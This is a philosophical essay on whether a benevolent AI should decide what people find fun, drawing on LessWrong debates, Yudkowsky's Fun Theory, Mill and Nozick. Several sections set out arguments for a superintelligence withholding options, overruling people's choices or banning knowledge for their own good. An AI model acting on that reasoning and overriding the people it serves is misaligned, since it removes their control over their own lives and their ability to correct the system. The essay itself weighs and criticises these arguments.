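# Should machines decide what people find fun, or should people choose for themselves with machine help?

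## How the question arose and what it asks

Writers on artificial intelligence have long imagined a benevolent machine far more capable than people. Such a machine might end hunger and disease, and would then face the less familiar task of making human lives enjoyable. For that it would need an outcome to aim for. The AI could work out that outcome itself, or people could choose it, with or without the AI's advice. This choice seldom arises so clearly today, because scarcity and work determine most of how people spend their days. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom removes those limits and asks what happens when no problems remain. According to the *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he regards most earlier utopias as "shallow" because their inhabitants still face scarcity and sickness and only handle them better.

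### A day in utopia, and an argument about it

One of the more direct arguments over who should decide what people find fun began in the comments on a short story, "Just another day in utopia". Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute on turning humanity's partly defined values into goals for AI, wrote it for friends at Christmas and posted it on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. The forum's index of stories, *Fiction*, dates it to 25 December 2011 and lists 118 comments.

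The heroine, Ishtar, wakes up inside a safe, in the hold of a triplane that is about to hit a rebuilt temple of Solomon. Benevolent Machines run this world and arrange such adventures according to each person's settings. Ishtar has chosen high excitement, though not the maximum, and has agreed to feel moderate pain. Her lover Ted accepts only brief, mild discomfort. The passers-by in a street gunfight have opted for slight excitement that week, so the bullets just miss them. A painter Ishtar meets has spent two centuries shaping a landscape at a safety level of zero, which almost nobody chooses, and has twice lost all of it. Ishtar has also asked for her adventures to have real consequences, so when a villain demands her last Stradivarius as ransom for Ted, she stands to lose a real violin.

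Most readers who commented liked this world. One called it a wasteful dystopia and preferred the crowded, hard-working future that the economist Robin Hanson has described. In the dispute over efficiency that followed, another reader replied that the story included too little about how the world ran for anyone to call it inefficient. This reader's own objection was that the Machines let people decide too much for themselves about their fun. The reader cited findings from cognitive psychology that people are not very good at judging what they really want, and argued that if enough people chose badly, they would become miserable, which would make them choose even worse. The reader called the result a "false dystopia", a world where people are miserable even though it has the means to make everyone happy.

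One respondent preferred to leave people in charge, arguing that machines that decided what was fun would probably end up wireheading everyone. Wireheading means producing pleasure directly, without the activities that normally lead to it. The respondent was not certain, asked whether the argument missed something, and went to read the essays on Fun Theory that had inspired the story.

A commenter answered that it depends on the criterion the machines use. They need not measure immediate pleasure, and a major point of Fun Theory is that it is a poor measure. The commenter also warned that human values are complex and a designer can get them wrong in many ways, but that people are "pretty bad at maximizing them too".

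The critic had assumed that Ishtar designed her life unaided. Another reply was that nothing in the story requires this. The system may have proposed that life as its best estimate of what she would enjoy, and she may simply have agreed.

Nobody in the thread produced evidence, and the critic appealed to psychology without naming an experiment. The last reply still somewhat weakens the critic's reading, because it shows how little we can tell from the settings about who made the decisions. Armstrong's text is compatible with that reply. In the Temple of Tea, a priest downloads Ishtar's history, runs thousands of simulations of her taste buds and brain stem, and serves what he believes is the best cup she has ever had. She nods her consent to the inspection but never says what kind of tea she would like.

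### Fun Theory

In *Fun Theory*, a series of essays from December 2008 and January 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how much fun there is in the universe, whether people will ever run out of it, and whether they could be having more. Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, took up George Orwell's complaint that utopian writers cannot seem to describe a place where anyone would want to live. He reasoned that if nobody can picture a good future, people may lose the motivation to work for one. "Fun" in these essays means what makes a life worth living from the inside. It includes challenge, novelty and control over one's own life as well as pleasure, and forum readers often capitalize it to mark this wider sense.

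Yudkowsky condensed the series in *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), and several of the laws concern futures that sound better than they would be. In one example, a tired, poor peasant is delighted to hear that heaven has streets of gold and no work, but might not enjoy it so much after two months. Making a video game easier does not always improve it, and Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of a life. A benevolent designer should therefore clear away drudgery to make room for better challenges, rather than try to abolish effort. In another law, Yudkowsky warns against filling utopia with things people believe they ought to enjoy, such as singing hymns for ever.

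The argument against using pleasure as the measure is that people value many things. LessWrong's reference page on *Fun Theory* lists love, learning, beauty, social life and challenge alongside pleasure, and calls it a common mistake to maximise only one of them. An AI that maximised only pleasure would have no reason to preserve the rest. Supporters of this argument often cite a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011) gives a version in which scientists offer to connect a person's brain to a machine that gives the greatest possible pleasure for the rest of a very long life. Anyone who declines apparently wants something besides pleasure.

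That inference is good evidence about what people want when they imagine the machine, but weaker evidence about what would be good for them. It relies on people judging an unfamiliar life from the outside, an ability that the critic in Armstrong's thread distrusted. A defender of pleasure can say that the refusal is a mistake. The word "want" covers several things, and separating them helps clarify what is at issue.

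### What people say, do, would want and feel

A man says on Friday that he wants to spend Saturday hiking, so hiking is his stated preference. On Saturday he watches television until dinner, as he did on the previous ten Saturdays. Television is his revealed preference, the one an observer would infer from his behaviour. He does not know that rain will close the trail or that an old friend is in town for only that day. If he had known this and thought it over, he would have wanted to see the friend, so lunch with the friend is his idealised preference. His experienced enjoyment is how good the hours of television felt as he watched, regardless of what he predicted on Friday or remembers on Sunday.

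A machine that served this man would behave quite differently depending on which of the four it followed. If it obeyed his words, it would send him to a closed trail in the rain. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, Wolchover (2020) compares a powerful AI to a genie that grants a seemingly innocent wish, such as an eco-friendly home, with consequences nobody intended. The remedy in the article is to teach machines people's true desires instead of giving them commands. But "true desires" can mean two things here. If the machine learns them from what the man does, it will supply more television.

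Yudkowsky's own proposal relies on idealised preferences, which he calls extrapolated volition. An AI would work them out and then act on them. One admirer of Armstrong's story praised it as a toy model of a world built that way. The proposal is appealing because the standard still comes from the person, with the errors removed, but the AI's conclusions are hard to check. The man has never said or done anything to suggest that he wants lunch with his friend, so his record would not reveal a mistake by the AI. If the standard were the enjoyment he experiences, he could at least report it, although a machine that aimed only at a high report could get one by wireheading him.

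### Three accounts of well-being

The choice among these depends partly on what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three groups, and "fun" means something different in each.

On the pleasure account, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (Buscicchi, 2021) calls this view prudential hedonism and defines it as the claim that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for the person concerned. Pleasure here includes all joy and gladness, not just bodily thrills (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Pleasure*, 2005). Fun is then one kind of pleasure, and an hour of it is valuable exactly to the extent that it feels good. A machine guided by this view would naturally aim for the enjoyment people experience, and a hedonist has to explain what, if anything, is wrong with wireheading,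 which means stimulating the brain directly to produce pleasure.

On the desire account, a life goes well when the person gets what they want, and many defenders add that the wants must be informed. Fun is therefore good for someone because they want it. Ishtar's terror in the falling triplane makes her life better because she asked for danger, while a pleasant afternoon she had no wish for adds nothing.

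The third account is a list of objective goods, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, which improve a life whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Everyday fun may be on the list. If this account is right, a machine could in principle detect that someone's life lacks a good they have never missed.

Fun Theory does not fit fully into any of the three accounts. It lists challenge, novelty, love and learning, which look like objective goods. But the LessWrong reference page on *Fun Theory* bases the list on human values, on the grounds that people have no other value system to start from, so the theory should serve the one they have rather than invent a new one. That is closer to the desire account, and specifically to its idealised version, because the page also allows that people may drop some values, such as bloodlust, after reflection. Both camps in the comment thread could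 therefore appeal to the same essays. The list can be read as a specification for a machine to carry out, but its basis in human values is also a reason to keep asking people what they value.

Everyday fun is narrower than this. In research on consumers, Oh (2022) defined it as "liberating engagement", a temporary release from psychological restriction through an absorbing and enjoyable activity. Novelty, company, spontaneity and clear limits in time or place all promote it, and Oh distinguishes it from happiness. The painter's two centuries of trimming oak trees may well be Fun in Yudkowsky's sense, but they hardly fit Oh's definition. Since this sort of fun depends on having restrictions to escape, it might be harder to have in a utopia where a machine had removed them all.

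### Three questions that the debate runs together

"Who decides what is fun?" sounds like a single question, and the commenters treated it as one. It contains at least three, and a person can answer each of them differently:

- Who sets the standard of enjoyment, that is, what counts as a good day or a good life?
- Who picks the activity?
- Who can overrule whom?

A diner who asks for "something spicy" sets the standard, lets the cook choose the dish and can send it back. The roles are often reversed for a small child, who picks the game while a parent decides what counts as a good afternoon and can end the game at any time.

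Armstrong's world resembles the restaurant. Ishtar sets the standard by choosing her levels of excitement and pain and asking for real consequences. The Machines pick the activity, including the mechanical tiger that interrupts her tea. She can halt an adventure by saying "pause", and she can refuse advice. Her friend Sigsimund has more than a century of practice in mending people's emotional lives and can consult Ishtar's full psychological profile. Sigsimund is entirely convinced that some time as a man would help Ishtar, but she thinks the idea is ridiculous, and nobody makes her do it.

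Seen this way, the commenters were partly addressing different questions. The fear of wireheading is about the standard, because a machine that chose adventures by Ishtar's own standard would have no reason to replace them with raw pleasure. The suggestion that the system proposed her life and she accepted it is about who picks the activity. The critic's complaint about too much customisation could be about either, and the remedy depends on which. Someone else has to set the standards if people set bad ones, but a good adviser might be enough if people only pick activities badly.

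Similar ambiguities appear elsewhere on the forum. *Natural wireheadings formal request* lists ordinary pleasures, from dancing to scratching an itch, that no future AI should take away. In the discussion of that post, one participant wrote that no society would be a utopia unless people could alter themselves safely and had "the right to choose one's own fun". That right covers the choice of activity and perhaps the standard for what counts as fun. Requiring the alterations to be safe gives someone a veto over them, but the participant didn't say who would hold it.

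Armstrong took up the veto in a later essay, *The Challenge of Writing Utopia*. People in a world of powerful AIs might wish to purge themselves of sinful thoughts, or to copy themselves ten trillion times. The AIs could grant such wishes perfectly, and Armstrong asks whether they should, and how anyone could forbid things in a utopia. Forbidding the purge for the person's own good would be paternalism, which means overriding or limiting someone's choice for their benefit. Ten trillion copies would also affect everybody else, so a ban could rest on other grounds. One reader of the earlier story was also concerned about the effect on others, complaining that all of humanity might lose one of the last Stradivarius violins so that Ishtar could have a slightly more thrilling day.

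A small case in the earlier story is harder to classify. When Ishtar finishes her tea, she notices that something has inhibited her dopamine system, so that she treasures the moment without craving another cup. Armstrong calls this an essential precaution against addiction but does not mention whether she asked for it.

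## The case for letting the machine decide

People who want machines to have more say in what people enjoy can point to small cases like Ishtar's tea. They argue that extra options often leave people worse off, and that a capable and kind machine would identify which ones to leave out.

### How an extra option can do harm

In *Harmful Options*, a December 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argues that extra options can leave real reasoners worse off because evaluating them takes effort. He accepts that an ideally rational agent should never do worse by having more options, since it can decline any offer it knows is worse than what it is already doing. But he points out that a programmer could write an unbeatable chess program in one line if the only legal move were the winning one.

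Extra options can hurt people in other ways too. Yudkowsky mentions research suggesting that long menus reduce satisfaction and that resisting temptation is tiring, but he also gives an example that depends on neither. Suppose a computer game has a side corridor, always visible out of the corner of the player's eye, that bypasses all the enemies and gives the player every item and all the experience that the hard route would have given. Yudkowsky thinks the game is less fun even for a player who wants the challenge and never takes the corridor, because with every alien shot the player knows there was an easier way. He also imagines a Devil who makes someone miserable just by offering wishes that the person always refuses.

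Readers supplied examples from real games. One said that players of *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* can bypass almost every obstacle through the vents, which spoils the rest of the design even for players who don't use them. Another plays *Skyrim* on a hard setting and feels tempted to lower it after each difficult battle, but still finds the game more satisfying that way. A third enjoys a choice most when the alternatives are clearly bad, because rejecting them feels like an achievement. These anecdotes suggest that the harm is real for some players and slight or absent for others. The problem would matter more in a world with a very powerful AI, because people could use the AI to bypass the work in almost any project. For example, a climber could ask it for a lift to the summit, or a novelist could ask it for the finished book.

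Offering people a bad option does more harm if they take it. Psychologists have documented many mistakes that people make repeatedly, and people also act against their own better judgement. Yudkowsky imagines an agent so far above humans that it sees them as flawed algorithms and knows for certain what they will choose. He asks whether it is benevolent to offer such people "choices that will assuredly be made wrongly". He doesn't answer outright, and he is careful not to recommend that human governments prohibit temptations. The case for removing such choices depends heavily on certainty, because an AI that was only 70 per cent sure would be taking the option away from some people who would have used it well.

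### Powers that people could not have built

Yudkowsky went further in *Devil's Offers* (25 December 2008), which discusses John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*. In the novel, superintelligent machines called Sophotechs serve a society that forbids no peaceful activity. Adults can have their own minds edited on request, and nobody may force a cure on a person who has destroyed their own judgement. The hero, Phaethon, tells his father that he cannot be free to succeed without being free to make mistakes. His father replies that "mistake" is a quaint word for good men annihilating themselves while everyone else has to stand by.

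Yudkowsky shares the father's worry. One moment of weakness in a very long life would be enough to ruin a person in that world. According to a summary from the forum's wiki, reposted by MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers*, people could stay safe there only by being constantly stern with themselves, and might not have much fun doing it. The Sophotechs never force anyone, but Yudkowsky objects that they hand people temptations those people could not have produced alone.

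To prevent this, Yudkowsky proposes that people may use a dangerous power only if they can build it unaided. Someone who wanted to edit their own brain could not ask a machine to do it or buy a kit. They would have to learn enough neuroscience to do it themselves. The more dangerous the power, the less help they would get. For the worst powers, they would also have to make the scientific discoveries, and an AI in sole charge of the world might be justified in banning textbooks in some fields. He hopes that by the time people are clever enough to hurt themselves this way, they will also be clever enough not to. He admits that the idea was turning into a science fiction plot.

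Hanson, who often argued with Yudkowsky in these comment threads, doubted that the rule would select the right people. He wrote that the ability to recreate a power from scratch does not seem a particularly strong sign that someone will use it well. Another reader objected that the rule stops people learning from the mistakes of others. Yudkowsky conceded that this was fair. He explained that he was used to AI research, where naive people fail to build anything and so hurt nobody. He wanted a lock that people could open only once they understood how dangerous the contents were.

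A third reader suggested only making people wait, for instance by requiring them to stick to a decision for ten continuous hours. That would deal with the moment of weakness in the novel and leave the textbooks alone, but it would not stop someone who was calmly mistaken for years.

### Who can be trusted to know

Under any such rule, somebody has to decide which powers are too dangerous to hand out. Yudkowsky is willing to leave this to the AI. He describes an acquaintance who drives across the country because flying scares him. Flying is much safer, but the man wants to be the one steering. Yudkowsky thinks people fear a future run by machines for the same reason. They can imagine any number of horrors and still feel safe as long as they tell themselves they would not choose them. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence may not be helping the man by offering him the option of driving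 if the feeling of control leads him to choose the more dangerous journey.

One reader pointed out that the average includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers, and guessed, without giving a source, that a careful person's risk might be about a tenth of the published figure. Even so, a machine that overrules someone needs information about that person, not just an average. Yudkowsky's superintelligence presumably would have that information, but a weaker adviser might not.

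To reject the AI's decision, a person has to trust their own judgement of what is good for them, and research on human error gives reasons to doubt it. They might reply that they at least know when their judgement is reliable, but that is another judgement, and Yudkowsky notes that experiments have not shown people to be good at estimating their own flaws either. This leads to a regress, because the same doubt applies to each further judgement. He asks whether, if the superintelligence is kind enough to care about people at all, they are wise to second-guess even its choice of who should decide.

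Yudkowsky thinks people resist this conclusion because history has taught them to be wary of handing over control. Human rulers are as foolish as everyone else, have poor incentives and are prone to corruption by power. A superintelligence need not share those faults, and people who have only dealt with human rulers may underestimate how far they could trust it. Yudkowsky admits that he once avoided this thought because he feared what others would say. He used to reassure people that a superintelligence would surely respect their decisions, and he now considers that a form of self-deception.

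The regress is a good reply to anyone who thinks their own judgement needs no defence. It is less useful for deciding whether to hand over control, because people have to rely on the same unreliable judgement to decide whether the AI is benevolent. Yudkowsky accepts that people should not trust every agent that claims to be trustworthy. His argument applies once a benevolent superintelligence exists and people have correctly recognised that it is benevolent.

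### Withholding options and choosing pleasures

Yudkowsky defends a fairly limited role for the machine. He is willing to accept that a benevolent superintelligence "may not offer certain choices", and he compares such limits to gravity, which keeps people from floating off into space but which nobody considers tyrannical. People who want to leave the planet can still study hard and build a spaceship, and the world would be more dangerous if a six-year-old could build one in an hour with string and cardboard.

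He does not say that the AI should choose people's pleasures for them. In *Harmful Options*, he compares a life without choices to *Progress Quest*, a computer game that plays itself, and says that reducing someone to that does not help them. In the comments on *Devil's Offers*, he says Fun Theory is partly an attempt to picture a well-designed world that respects free will and self-determination. In a remark a reader quoted under *Free to Optimize*, he counts the wish not to be "optimized too hard by an outside agent" as part of human morality.

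The critic in Armstrong's thread thought the Machines let people customise too much of their fun, and was at least open to letting machines decide more of it. That would require a machine to know much more about people. It can withhold a brain-editing kit from Ishtar if it knows only that the kit would ruin her, but to plan her day it has to know which of many harmless days she would like best, and whether she would like it as much if she had not picked it herself.

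The line between machines deciding and people choosing with machine help may be hard to hold in practice. About three years after *Devil's Offers*, a reader proposed that the AI should refuse to help only with choices whose results would be horrifying, such as eternal torture, total self-destruction or the loss of one's sense of boredom. It should still help someone do something that would alienate all their friends. A second reader asked what the forbidden cases had in common, and how anyone could tell whether choosing to be friendless forever was horrifying enough to join them. The first reader had called the rule a bare minimum but gave only examples, with no principle for adding to them. An AI that kept forbidding more choices would eventually leave people only one option, and would then be choosing their pleasures for them.

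### A milder claim about language models

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a much more modest proposal about the language models that people already ask for advice. Developers train these models partly by having people compare answers and mark the one they prefer, then making similar answers more likely. This works well for code or a summary, which a user can judge at once. But with advice about a relationship or a bad habit, the most welcome answer may not be the one that helps. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time, but over several weeks it can keep the user from facing the situation, and rating each answer separately would not reveal this.

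They want every provider to offer at least one opt-in mode that it trains and tests for long-term well-being. The mode would count as successful if a user later had fewer regrets, saw their situation more clearly or made progress towards their goals. An easier way to train for this would be to score single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. A harder way would be to collect reports afterwards and compare whole conversations by how they turned out.

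Anderson and colleagues see risks in both guidance and free choice. Heavy-handed advice provokes resistance, while unfettered choice guided only by self-interest does not reliably make people better off. They would let the user pick the model's role. A "concierge" does as asked, a "collaborator" thinks the problem through with the user, and a "coach" challenges the user when it matters. A model that disagrees should briefly explain why, citing the evidence or the user's own stated goals, and the user can overrule it or switch modes at any time. Anderson and colleagues reply to the objection that this is still paternalism by saying that everything is open and reversible. They also concede that defaults, labels and interface design can steer people even in an opt-in system, and want these audited too.

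The user therefore keeps the veto and picks the role, but the provider does much to set the standard because it decides which later outcomes to measure. The veto also limits what a coach can do, because someone who most needs to hear an unwelcome truth can switch to the concierge just as it starts to hurt. Yudkowsky's superintelligence might not have offered that option. Anderson and colleagues report no trial of such a mode, so it is too early to say how many people would choose the coach or stay with it.

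### The wireheading objection

Many people would accept a coach they could switch off but still refuse to let a machine decide what is fun, because they expect that to end in wireheading. They reason that a machine meant to make people enjoy themselves needs a measure of success, and the obvious one is how much pleasure they feel. A powerful machine will look for the easiest and most reliable way to raise that measure. Stimulating Ishtar's brain is far easier than arranging a falling triplane, a gunfight and a mechanical tiger, and it always works. On this view, greater intelligence makes things worse, because a more intelligent machine finds the shortcut sooner.

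The reply in Armstrong's thread was that the criterion is at fault. If the criterion includes real challenge, a person lying in bliss scores badly on it, and a cleverer machine will be better at avoiding that result. This logic is correct. The objection shows that a machine with a crude criterion would wirehead people, not that any machine with authority would. People who decide for themselves can also end up wireheaded. Wright's novel is full of adults who are free to do whatever they like to their own minds.

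The reply is harder to put into practice than it sounds, because adding more feelings to the list of what matters doesn't rule out wireheading. In the *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom's utopians could add a sense of meaning to their bliss as easily as pleasure. Presumably they could also add a sense of having overcome a challenge. The criterion therefore has to consider what people actually do as well as how their lives feel to them.

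Bostrom urges readers not to dismiss wireheading by reflex. He argues that it disgusts us mainly because its nearest existing equivalents, such as drugs, are tawdry. A good version might let someone walk through the woods at sunrise with the joy they felt at the birth of their first child. According to the *Book Review*, the remaining objection is that it feels like cheating, and people disagree about what counts as cheating.

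### Who picks the criterion

If everything depends on the criterion, it matters a great deal who chooses it. Hanson raised a version of this problem in the first comment on *Harmful Options*. He wrote that the hard question is whom you trust to remove your choices, and whether they are justified in doing so even if you don't trust them. Yudkowsky returned to the regress in his reply, saying the problem would be simple if people could always say when they were to be trusted. He added that this applied to everyone in the conversation, which includes the people who hope to design the AI. He thought one adult is very rarely justified in removing another's choices without consent. Parents are an exception, because they know far more than the child, are built to care about it, and have a long record that people can examine. He then remarked that things are different "out in the transhuman spaces",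 but did not say how. A new superintelligence might match a parent in knowledge and, if its designers succeeded, in care, but it would have no record for people to examine.

Under *Devil's Offers*, Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on why he bothered to work out what a friendly AI would decide in particular cases, if the answer to every disagreement would be that the AI is smarter and more moral than you. He added that if Yudkowsky meant to test AI designs against his own moral intuitions, other people had good reason to ask how far they trusted those intuitions. Yudkowsky answered that some readers thought he wanted to create "a God to rule us all", and that examples might correct that impression better than abstract theory. Hanson said that the essay reinforced it.

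Another commenter, Phil Goetz, said more bluntly that it was creepy to hear such talk from someone who planned to build an AI that would take over the world. Yudkowsky declined to respond, saying Goetz had often misrepresented him.

Yudkowsky gave a more substantial answer in a discussion with Hanson under *What I Think, If Not Why*. He wanted the AI to implement everyone's "reflective equilibria", the views they would each settle on after thinking things through. He presented this as an attempt to be fair, like dividing a pie into three equal shares when he could have seized all of it. In another exchange he argued that nobody with unlimited power can escape responsibility by leaving the decision to others, because that is also a decision and has consequences. His approach answers the charge that he wants to impose his own taste in fun, but the designer still has influence because someone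 must specify what counts as thinking things through. Hanson's worry about whose intuitions to trust applies to that step as well.

Boredom shows how much may depend on this decision. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky ranks it with sympathy and consciousness as one of the three most important human qualities, and says that losing any one of them would mean losing most of the future's expected value. Another LessWrong contributor suggested in *Utopic Nightmares* that a future society might edit boredom out of human minds once further progress no longer made up for living with less than perfect pleasure.

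A reader of that post objected in *Against Against Boredom* and offered a small model to explain why. An agent tries to maximise V, the number of future states it can still reach. Its feelings at any moment follow the change in V, plus a constant c:

R(t) = V(t+1) − V(t) + c

When life stops developing, V stays the same and the agent just feels c. In humans c seems to be clearly negative. We experience this as boredom, which pushes us to try something else. Making c positive would produce endless bliss but leave V unchanged, so the agent would feel better without being better off. The contributor who had proposed this edit agreed that nobody should attempt it until its effects were fully understood, but argued that growth might one day bring so little that people would do better to enjoy the maximum. The model cannot settle this question because it is based on the assumption that the number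 of open possibilities is what really matters, which someone who cares most about how life feels has no reason to accept.

The disagreement can also arise within one person. A LessWrong commenter once planned to have an aligned AI reconfigure their brain so that they never felt bored, and felt lucky to want this. A couple of years later, they said they were deeply distressed by the prospect of AI doing everything, because they could not enjoy life without being useful and competing with others. An AI that consulted this person would have received opposite instructions depending on the year, and would have needed some way to decide which to follow.

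## The case for people choosing for themselves

One answer to that problem is that the AI should leave the choice between the two instructions to the commenter, who should find out what suits them and remain free to change their mind again. People defend this answer with several arguments, some of which fail if a machine understands people better than they understand themselves.

### Mill's experiments of living

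John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), defended people's freedom to live as they like at their own risk. He argued mainly against letting custom decide how people live. The experience behind a custom may be too narrow, or people may have misread it. A custom can also suit most people and still be wrong for someone with an unusual character or in unusual circumstances, and Mill thought that person should work out what applied to them. He wrote that a man cannot get a coat that fits unless it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouseful to choose from, and he doubted that fitting him with a life was any easier.

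Mill also thought that everybody gains when people try different ways of living, which he called "experiments of living". He admitted that few people's experiments would improve on existing practice, but thought that human life would stagnate without those few.

Much of this argument might not apply to a sufficiently capable machine. Mill's coat example supports using a skilled tailor as much as it supports choosing one's own clothes, and the priest in Armstrong's Temple of Tea, who simulates Ishtar's taste buds before he serves her, has about as much of that skill as anyone could want. If a machine could also simulate whole lives, people might learn from its predictions instead of from each other's mistakes. It would still need evidence about ways of living that nobody had tried, so some experiments would probably remain useful.

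Mill's description of his own society is a problem for both sides. He complained that people thought first of conformity even in what they did for pleasure, until they had no inclinations of their own left. A machine that learned from such people's behaviour would learn their conformity. But if Mill was right, their own choices were not a good guide either.

The part of Mill's argument that holds up best does not depend on who knows more. He held that people use judgement, perception and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these abilities, like muscles, improve only with use. He accepted that someone might be led along a good path without using them, but asked what that person would be worth as a human being. He imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, fight battles and say prayers, and thought that replacing even the imperfect people of his day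 with them would be a considerable loss.

The idea that choosing develops character is a good reason for people to make many of their own choices, though perhaps not all of them, since character can develop without their making every choice. The argument also depends on a developed character being valuable in itself. A hedonist would ask whether making these choices makes life more pleasant.

### The $250 gift

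In *Free to Optimize* (January 2009), Yudkowsky discusses whether people can steer their own futures. He starts with the legal principle that courts follow earlier decisions, which makes the law predictable, so that people can plan around it. Help from a much more intelligent being could make planning pointless. People who trust the help completely may stop trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do. The help may also be so thorough that what happens to people no longer depends on what they choose.

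Yudkowsky illustrates this loss of control with an example. An AI's goal is for a woman to have at least $1,000,000. It studies her mind and circumstances, predicts that she will earn $999,750 if left alone, and gives her $250. She then earns $999,750, as predicted.

It seems natural to say that she made 99.975 per cent of the money and the AI contributed 0.025 per cent. But if she had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that as well and given her the whole million. For any earnings e below $1,000,000, the AI's gift is 1,000,000 − e, so her total is

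e + (1,000,000 − e) = 1,000,000

and her effort cancels out. Now suppose that a different AI gives her a flat $1,000,000 and leaves her to earn the rest. Her total is 1,000,000 + e, which comes to $1,999,750. The table extends the example to other levels of effort.

| She earns | Top-up gift | Total with top-up | Total with flat gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
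| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The flat gift is 4,000 times the $250, but it constrains her less because every dollar she earns is one she would not otherwise have had.

A sceptic can reply that if the woman stopped working after the first AI gave her $250 and left, she would have $250 and not a million. Yudkowsky's answer relies on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a very reliable predictor. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it foresees that the player will take that box alone and leave behind another containing $1,000. Players who take only the closed box reason as if their decision settles what the predictor foresaw. By the same reasoning, if the woman were the sort of person who would decide not to work, the AI would have given her $1,000,000 in the first place.

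A more serious objection is that Yudkowsky's argument seems to make the value of her achievement depend on the AI's private reasoning. Suppose the second AI gave her the flat million because it wanted her to have exactly $1,999,750. The gift, her work and the total are unchanged, but his argument implies that she has lost control again. It is then hard to see how any AI could help her safely. Yudkowsky accepts the implication. He would not care who cured cancer as long as somebody did, but he does care how he gets his own million, and he thinks an AI should respect that.

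One reader suggested a simpler test: ask what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less. Another added that the difference in outcomes should be in proportion to the difference in her actions. This improves the argument considerably, because nobody has to judge the AI's private thoughts. An AI determined to reach $1,999,750 would have changed its gift if she had planned to work less, so it fails the test. In practice, though, it may be hard to establish what an AI would have done.

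Yudkowsky's own solution is for the AI to give people a world with better rules and then stop intervening. He observes that people would pray to anything resembling a god, but they deal with gravity by learning how it works and using it. The improved rules would have to be as stable as gravity and simple enough for people to understand, a standard he thinks modern legal systems fail badly. A commenter doubted that this was possible, because the improvements people want, such as fewer cruel accidents, may be so complicated to specify that applying the rules would require intelligence. People would then be living under the control of an alien mind again.

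The same loss of control could affect enjoyment. If an AI secretly adjusted every holiday so that all were equally delightful, a family could still choose between Norway and Naples, but the choice would not affect how much they enjoyed themselves. A more capable machine would make this problem worse, so the argument holds up better as machines improve than Mill's point about ill-fitting coats. But it is less persuasive to people who do not mind how their pleasures come about, and Yudkowsky offers no evidence about how many people share his preference.

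### The experience machine

People may also want their choices, friends and achievements to be real. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that offers any experience a person wants, not just pleasure. The person floats in a tank but feels as if they are writing a great novel or making a friend. They pick two years of experiences from a large library, forget that they are in the tank, and come out briefly to pick the next two years. In a 1989 version, they plug in for life.

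Nozick thought we would refuse because we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who had floated in a tank for years was brave or kind. The tank would also cut us off from any reality deeper than the one people have made. He then imagined a machine that would turn us into whoever we wished to be, and another that would produce any result we wanted in the world. He was most disturbed that such machines would live our lives for us. In 1989 he added that we want to actually choose, and to choose freely, not just appear to.

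Nozick's experience machine is a slightly awkward argument for letting people choose, because its customers select their own experiences and could freely decide to spend their lives in the tank. The argument works better against a machine that gives people only the feeling of having chosen.

Surveys have made philosophers less sure what it means when people refuse to plug into the experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 per cent of participants refused in one test of Nozick's 1974 version, and 71 per cent refused in a test of a shorter version. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education described it, you learn that your whole life so far has been a computer program and are asked whether you would like to be unplugged. If people cared mainly about reality, most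 should say yes.

In the version of Nozick's experience machine that his critics often cite, only 13 per cent of people chose reality. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, shows that this was 3 people out of 24, in a version where life outside would be worse. Leaving would also have meant losing everyone they knew, and another philosopher's experiments suggest that this exaggerated the effect. De Brigard attributes the result to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still defends this explanation and points out that people already find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

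Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking students to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine, and 55 per cent chose the machine. In an earlier round, 75 of 124 students thought such a stranger should connect, compared with 45 of 93 when the stranger had not spent half his life there. That difference is about 12 percentage points, while the gap between the 55 per cent result and the result for Nozick's version is about 39. The bias therefore seems to explain part of the usual answer but not most of it. Some of the rest may come from people ignoring the instructions, since about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine did so for reasons the scenario rules out, such as a fear that it would break down.

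Another variation gives Nozick some support. When researchers replaced the tank with a pill that improves how people feel but leaves their perception of the world intact, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this mainly to the pill not threatening people's contact with reality, and partly to pills being more familiar. This suggests some people object more to losing contact with reality than to artificial pleasure.

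Weijers concludes that his improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter. People who considered it split almost evenly over what would be best for the same stranger. Whoever is right, a machine that put everyone in the tank, or kept everyone out of it, would override the considered opinion of many people.

### One standard for everyone

Frischmann and Selinger (2020), in *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, turn this into a question about power. They replace Nozick's plug-in machine with a network of smart devices that covers the Earth and gives everybody the greatest possible happiness at the lowest cost. They ask whether you would build it, given that nobody could opt out.

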